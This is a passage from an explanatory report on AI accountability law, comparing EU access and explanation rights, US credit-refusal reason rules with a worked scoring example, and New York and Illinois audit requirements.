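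| AI Act, Article 92 | Evaluation of general-purpose models, including weights | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Access and explanations for the AI Office | Applies, though many high-risk duties come later |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yearly independent audits of the largest platforms | Applies |

The Omnibus also removed an obstacle to measuring fairness gaps. Kowalski (2026) explains in *AI Act* that organisations that build or use any AI system may now process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. Previously, this permission covered only high-risk systems. The change should make it easier for companies to test for gaps between ethnic groups, but it doesn't by itself give outside auditors the data. Kowalski also reports that a second reform, which would amend the GDPR, was still before the European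 Parliament in August.

### Credit refusals in the United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific principal reasons, so they can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Unlike the GDPR right, this requirement applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

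The official commentary suggests ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who passed or only just passed. Suppose the lender compares the applicant who scored 490 with people who narrowly got loans. They averaged 512 points, made up of the 400 that everyone starts with and the figures below.

| Feature | Average points of those who narrowly passed | This applicant's points | Difference |
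|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +130 | +140 | +10 |
| Debts | −30 | −60 | −30 |
| Years in the job | +20 | +30 | +10 |
| Postcode | −8 | −20 | −12 |

The lender would give debts as the main reason and postcode as the second. It wouldn't list income, because the applicant earns more than most people who narrowly passed. Yet the advice from the counterfactual method described earlier was to earn €200 more a month. Both are correct answers to different questions. The commentary also allows lenders to use other comparison groups, which might produce a third answer.

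The American notice also contains less than C-203/22 seems to require. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or how much it affected the decision. A reason this brief may be enough for someone to spot a debt that isn't theirs, but it is poor guidance for anyone deciding what to change.

### Hiring audits in New York, and Illinois from 2028

New York City took the other approach for hiring. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. For sex and for race or ethnicity, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Unlike the 80% rule of thumb, the law doesn't set a minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the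 tool. The law also doesn't entitle rejected candidates to an explanation.

Student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or is exempt.

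Enforcement didn't resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints, which is a weak method because candidates may not know a tool has assessed them.

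A new Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first law to require such audits. It will give outside auditors a legal basis for their work that today's voluntary agreements lack. New York's experience suggests that it matters who decides which companies are covered and who checks that the audits happen.

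### Do explanation duties protect people or replace scrutiny?

Consumer groups argue that people need explanations because nobody else will look at their case. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, points out that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why a company made it. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for companies, likewise says people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

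Suppose a lender refuses 4,500 people a year, 45 of them (1%) because of a mistake in their file. If the mistakes affect both of the groups being compared equally, they won't widen the fairness gap, so an audit of the gap won't detect them. Each of the 45 could recognise the mistake in a letter that properly explained the refusal, because they know their own debts better than an auditor does.

The opposing argument is that explanations leave the job of checking a model to the people least able to do it. Lilian Edwards, the law professor who criticised auditors' secure rooms, and Michael Veale made this case in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They argue that people who have been harmed usually want something done about it rather than an explanation, and that auditors who test a system's inputs and outputs from outside may achieve more. An applicant cannot see the 15-point gap from their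 own letter. A lender could also cite thousands of well-written letters as proof of its openness and resist a real inspection. Busuioc and colleagues have much the same worry about explanations replacing transparency.

Both sides are right about the people they have in mind. The danger that an explanation will replace access, or the reverse, seems real where the law grants only one of them, but New York shows that an audit requirement can be ineffective too. EU law mostly avoids treating access and explanation as alternatives, since a company that has explained a decision to a customer must still give the authority access to its documents.

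Access and explanations could also support each other. An authority could rerun a random sample of the lender's cases and compare the results with the letters. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities demand the information they need for their work. C-203/22 does not oblige them to make such checks unprompted, so a false letter may go unnoticed until someone like CK complains.
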